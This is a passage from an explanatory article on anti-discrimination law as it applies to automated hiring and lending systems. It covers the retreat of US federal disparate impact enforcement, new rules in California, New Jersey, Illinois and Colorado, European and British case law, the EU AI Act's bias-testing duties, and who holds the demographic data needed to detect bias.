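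Reading the statute as a search for hidden intent also works poorly for software. Banks and colleagues argue that an AI system has no intent, and that its complexity makes it hard to infer anyone else's intent from its decisions. The makers of the hospital software predicted cost, which was sensible for a programme meant to save money. If an employer made the same kind of mistake in a hiring model, a court would find no bad motive. A supporter of the office's view could answer that such an employer has done nothing wrong. Whether that is right depends on whether discrimination lies in the reasons for a decision or in its effects, which the constitutional cases have not settled.

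### What remains in force

The opinion of 9 June binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It can't amend Title VII or overrule *Griggs*, and courts don't have to follow it. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims, and so can state agencies under their own laws.

A federal investigator can demand an employer's records before anyone sues, but a rejected applicant often doesn't know that software made the decision. The EEOC has stopped pursuing disparate impact claims, as Ogletree Deakins notes, so applicants who suspect an unequal effect will have to sue privately and find a lawyer willing to pay for the statistical analysis.

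Rescinding the Uniform Guidelines would also deprive employers of an official method of proving business necessity, although the defence itself is in the statute and would remain. The National Law Review describes the Guidelines as a safe harbour that courts had long accepted, and calls it an open question whether judges will keep using their validation principles. An employer that discards its validation studies because the Guidelines are gone may still need them in court.

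### State laws on automated decisions

States have moved in the other direction, by different routes.

In October 2025, California civil rights rules took effect that apply the state's existing employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. Employers must keep the data from these systems for four years. The rules do not require employers to test for bias, but they give employers a good reason to do so, because testing or failing to test can count as evidence when someone brings a claim.

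New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025. They cover employment, housing and lending, and apply to automated tools. An organisation there can be liable under state law for disparate impact that federal agencies have stopped pursuing.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. It also bars them from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group, and requires them to tell workers and applicants that they use AI for these purposes. The ZIP code ban is simple to apply, but it does not cover combinations of other variables that can reveal the same information.

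Colorado's 2024 act was the most ambitious, at least as passed. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and it required users to carry out regular impact assessments. It applied to lending, housing, health care and insurance as well as jobs. Legislators then postponed its start from February to June 2026. Because they had already amended the act once before it took effect, a company should check the current text rather than rely on the 2024 version.

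The four states differ most in whether they require anyone to look for a gap. Colorado's original act did, as New York City's audit law does for hiring tools. Illinois forbids discriminatory effects but lets employers decide how to find them. A national company may end up testing everywhere, because running a tested model in some states and an untested one in the rest would be awkward.

### European and British law

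European law has no equivalent of the American constitutional dispute. The EU's equality directives prohibit indirect discrimination, and a claimant does not need to show that a neutral rule was meant to discriminate.

In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had put meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district to prevent tampering. In most other places, its meters were at head height. The customer who complained ran a shop in the district but was not Roma. The court held that she could still rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because the practice harmed her along with her neighbours. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the discrimination was direct or indirect, and whether the company could have prevented tampering in a less harmful way. The same questions arise when an automated system applies a rule based on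 postcode.

British law on causation is close to the opposite of the office's reading. In *Essop v. Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority candidates for promotion in the civil service had passed a skills test at about 40 per cent of the white candidates' rate. Nobody could explain the difference, and the Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to. It added that the reason for a group's disadvantage may lie outside the employer's control, such as women's larger share of childcare. An employer therefore could not defend the gap filter at the first stage by attributing the disadvantage to how households divide their work. It would have to justify the filter as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The ruling also helps claimants facing an opaque model, because they can prove its effect without knowing how it works.

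British public bodies must also consider equality before they act. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty when it tested live facial recognition on crowds. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the manufacturer had kept its training data confidential. The force's failure to check breached the duty even though the court did not find that the software was biased.

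The EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems, including systems for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, to examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect and reduce them. The act sets no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule. Its original timetable applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for such systems, to December 2027 at the latest, so the original date may no longer apply.

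European organisations therefore have a stronger duty to avoid indirect discrimination, but data protection law makes it hard for them to record ethnicity. The act's exception for sensitive data only partly solves this problem.

### Who must look, and who holds the data

Private employers tested their software because they might have to defend the results under Title VII, which never directly required testing. That risk is now lower but remains, and employers covered by state or city rules have further reasons to test.

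Losing the EEO-1 reports will matter more for deciding whom to investigate than for tracing a gap to a rule. The reports count employees, not applicants, and combine many jobs in each category. If the employer with the gap filter hired 20 of its 1,000 applicants into a workforce of several thousand, the filter's effect would hardly show in the reports. Karla Gilbride, a former general counsel of the EEOC, told NPR that the data was valuable for quickly identifying which employers to focus on.

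Lucas replies that the commission can still subpoena demographic data during an investigation. But an investigator needs a reason to open one, and the reports often helped provide it. A subpoena also can't recover figures that an employer never recorded. According to Seyfarth, Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against ending the reports, said workforce data has other uses, including validation studies and employers' own assessments.

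The EEOC estimated that employers spent about 5.2 million hours and $273 million a year on the reports. Barnes & Thornburg's *The End of an Era?* (2026) points out that the federal change does not affect state reports, for which large employers will still need much of the same information. California, for example, collects pay data by race, ethnicity and sex from private employers with at least 100 workers.

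The federal government never held most of the data that could reveal a rule's effect. Employers hold applicants' records, often on a vendor's servers under contracts that limit how the vendor can use them. Mortgage lenders still report applicants' race under a separate statute, but most other lenders can only estimate it. In Europe, a statistics office may be the only body that can link decisions to people's origins.

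Companies that continue to test may also keep the results private. The National Law Review advises employers to keep analysing their workforce data, but through lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege protects the findings. The ruling on Workday's bias tests suggests that privilege can protect such results. A company may then know exactly which rule excludes more women or older people, while the applicants it rejected have to gather the evidence themselves.
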